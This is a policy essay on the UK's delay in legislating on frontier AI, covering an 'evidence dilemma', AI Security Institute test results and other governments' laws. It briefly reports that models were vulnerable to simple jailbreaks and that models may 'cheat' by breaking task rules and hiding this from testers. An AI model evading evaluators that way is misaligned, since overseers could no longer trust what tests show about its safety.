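The government faced what the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, called an "evidence dilemma". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts wrote the report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. AI can gain abilities quickly, before researchers have much evidence about the risks. Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or act too late to prevent harm.

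The experts also described ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance how to respond to a particular warning sign, so that it doesn't have to start the argument from scratch when the sign appears. It can also require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

How much a government should fear acting early depends on how easily it can correct a mistake. Suppose AI will turn out to be either very risky or not very risky over the next five years, and a year of research will show which. If it is very risky, each year without a law causes a loss of 10 units. If it isn't, each year with a law causes a loss of 2 units through wasted effort and slower innovation. The table uses invented figures to show the expected loss under four policies, assuming the law works perfectly.

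| Policy | 10% chance that AI is very risky | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never legislate | 5 | 10 |
| Pass a permanent law now | 9 | 8 |
| Pass a law now that lapses after a year unless Parliament renews it | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Wait a year for the research, then decide | 1 | 2 |

Waiting is best when the chance of high risk is below one in six, and the temporary law is best above that. A permanent law looks like a very bad choice when the chance is 10%. In its 2024 case for patience, DSIT treated legislation as if it were nearly permanent, warning that acting too soon would leave Britain "unable to adapt quickly to emerging risks". Yet in the same document it proposed that any rules should use thresholds based on the computing power used in training and on tests of dangerous abilities, which officials could adjust as AI developed. Such a law would be closer to the temporary law than to the permanent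 one.

The last row also assumes that the research will produce an answer without a law. If developers can withhold the information it needs, a government that waits learns nothing, and at 10% its best choice without a law still loses 5 units on average. With a temporary law requiring developers to provide the information, the average loss would be only 1.8 units.

### What the AI Security Institute found

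DSIT gave the job of producing the evidence to the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI tests advanced models, often before release. It is not a regulator, and DSIT did not expect it to certify any system as safe. Its findings were meant to shape the government's rules.

AISI's early results could have supported either side. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. But the models had limited hacking ability: several could solve cybersecurity problems meant for high school students but struggled with university-level ones. A minister could reasonably have concluded that the companies' safeguards were poor but that there was still time to act.

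That defence weakened as models improved. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and progress was faster still with the strongest models released since then.

The speed matters because a law takes time to pass. Suppose the first binding duties apply 18 months after the decision to legislate. If task length doubles every eight months, models will by then manage tasks nearly five times as long, or about 12 times as long if it doubles every five months. A government that starts drafting only when models reach a dangerous level will therefore be late, so its trigger has to be well below that level.

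These test results do not measure harm. An attacker needs access to a model and a target with weak defences, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. There is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, although victims and investigators may also have become better at recognizing them.

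AISI has also studied what it calls cheating, when a model acts outside its task or breaks the rules it was given. The research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models become more capable, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This would make later evidence less reliable, because a model that hides its behaviour from testers may look safer than it is.

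On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. It warned that AI companies were using their models to build the next ones, and that AI improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but it remained "highly uncertain".

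The letter included a warning that signs of AI systems improving themselves may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico. Anyone who waits for proof might therefore get it too late for it to affect the decision.

### A source of evidence but no trigger

The government had a named source of evidence, which Open Philanthropy lacked for its slow growth, but it did not say which evidence would lead to a bill. In 2024 DSIT's open questions included "when should the government and regulators intervene?" and what the threshold should be. In November 2026, 33 months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

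Ministers have said that AISI's work builds an evidence base to inform decisions, but they have not named a result that would bring the bill forward. Without such a standard, the government could treat each new finding as a reason to keep watching, like a research manager who calls a project an option but sets no condition for stopping it.

DSIT's 2024 conditions don't fill this gap, since words such as "adequate" and "confident" leave the judgment to the minister of the day. Several of the conditions were at least partly met by late 2026. AISI doubted that existing techniques would be enough for future models, and the business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents. The condition that effective measures exist is harder to meet. If nobody knows how to make a much more capable system safe, Parliament can't write the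 method into law, but it can still require developers to report incidents, let independent experts check their claims and stop a release when a regulator tells them to.

The government's assessment of the risks was also lopsided. DSIT set out the risks of acting too early, including rules that became outdated or stifled innovation. It recognized that competition could weaken companies' voluntary commitments, but it did not estimate what might be lost in a year's delay. Waiting also burdens businesses. In a debate in Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker complained that companies were expected to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules yet left "in a state of flux".

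Parliament can pass an AI law in any year, but a later law may achieve less. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and the business committee noted that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The supply of evidence was also at risk, because AISI relied on voluntary access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 that testing had resumed. A British law might not have prevented the interruption, since American companies have to obey their own government. Still, a government waiting for evidence has a strong reason to secure its supply, and the general case for caution about legislating doesn't apply well to a narrow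 law on testing access and incident reports.

Labour took office in July 2024 promising to legislate, Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and Burnham became prime minister ten months later. The delay outlasted all these changes, so personal attachment to an earlier decision is an unlikely cause, and each new minister seems to have inherited the same pressures. Labour's promise also weakens the official explanation that the government lacks evidence, because a party that promises binding rules has presumably decided that it knows enough to write some.

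### Rival explanations

There is still some case for caution. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, argued in June 2026 that existing regulators, rather than a single AI regulator, should apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hospitals and lenders use AI differently, and their own regulators know more about those uses than a new body would.

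Ministers used a similar argument, but it doesn't fit the frontier bill, which was supposed to cover only the few most capable models. In April 2026 an MP asked about independent safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. DSIT had agreed with that in 2024 and then explained why the most capable models were an exception.

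The evidence for alignment with Washington is suggestive. The Guardian's report rests on unnamed sources, but the interruption to AISI's testing showed that Britain had something to lose by annoying the American government. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this with Burnham's position. Burnham was evidently willing to disagree in public, but imposing legal duties on American companies would be a bigger step. If ministers held back to protect AISI's access, their reason had some substance, but it differed from the one they gave.

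Economic aims have more documentary support. In June 2026 the UK government said in its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) that it aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. Six months earlier, a minister answering a debate on AI safety had talked about new AI growth zones (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). Neither statement proves that ministers sacrificed safety to growth. The government also argued in the June response that people will adopt AI widely only if they are confident that it is safe, and the business committee used the same argument to support legislation.

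Competing bills and disagreement about scope probably account for part of the delay. A dispute about AI and copyright dominated the last stages of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and Kyle's plan to add copyright to the AI bill made that bill larger and harder to agree on. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government was still struggling in October 2026 to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. This is a familiar kind of organizational inertia, in which a bill can lose its place to one that is ready even if nobody opposes it.

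These explanations overlap, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed. AISI had measured faster progress in cyber tasks by February 2026, but Burnham took personal charge only at the end of November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter. This timing suggests that the attack may have prompted him to act when months of measurements had not. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

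Even then, Burnham did not announce a frontier AI bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four principles, a new cabinet committee and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, whose leaders will meet in Britain in November 2027. He accepted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. The only bill he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

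Ministers had planned to amend that bill to cover some AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, objected that the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Narayan had promised in the same announcement to "legislate wherever necessary". That phrase has the same weakness as DSIT's conditions, because it leaves open who decides what is necessary and on what evidence.

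Backbenchers and peers have proposed their own AI bills while the government's has been delayed. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, argued that a "wait and see" approach was no longer acceptable (Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's capacity to damage national security by overcoming human authorities. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

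### Governments that legislated

Other governments acted on much the same evidence. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its legal duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a law in December 2025 that will require large developers, from January 2027, to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators considered a bill in 2025 that proposed yearly outside audits.

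Other governments' decisions to legislate earlier don't by themselves show that Britain was wrong to wait. Governments may legislate early for poor reasons, and these laws are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent much harm. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, which supports DSIT's warning about acting before the details are ready.

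California and the EU also have more power than Britain to make companies comply, because several of the leading developers are based in California and the EU is a much larger market. British readers can also see the safety plans that companies publish for California or Brussels, so a British law would add less. In the earlier model, Britain might be in its zone of inaction while the others were outside theirs. But Britain can't rely on their laws for everything, because incident reports go to Californian and EU authorities, and those laws give British ministers no power to stop a release.

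Britain could also learn by watching how the foreign laws work. Incident reports might show whether companies disclose problems promptly, and enforcement might show which duties are too vague. Waiting would be reasoned if ministers named the results they were waiting for and set a date for their decision.

California came closer to doing that. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, objecting that it focused on the size of models and not on how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. That September he signed a less strict law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Newsom had set no trigger either, but he had asked for particular advice and acted within months of receiving it. Britain's nearest equivalents were DSIT's promise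 of an update by the end of 2024 and Kyle's promise of legislation within a year, and neither produced a bill.
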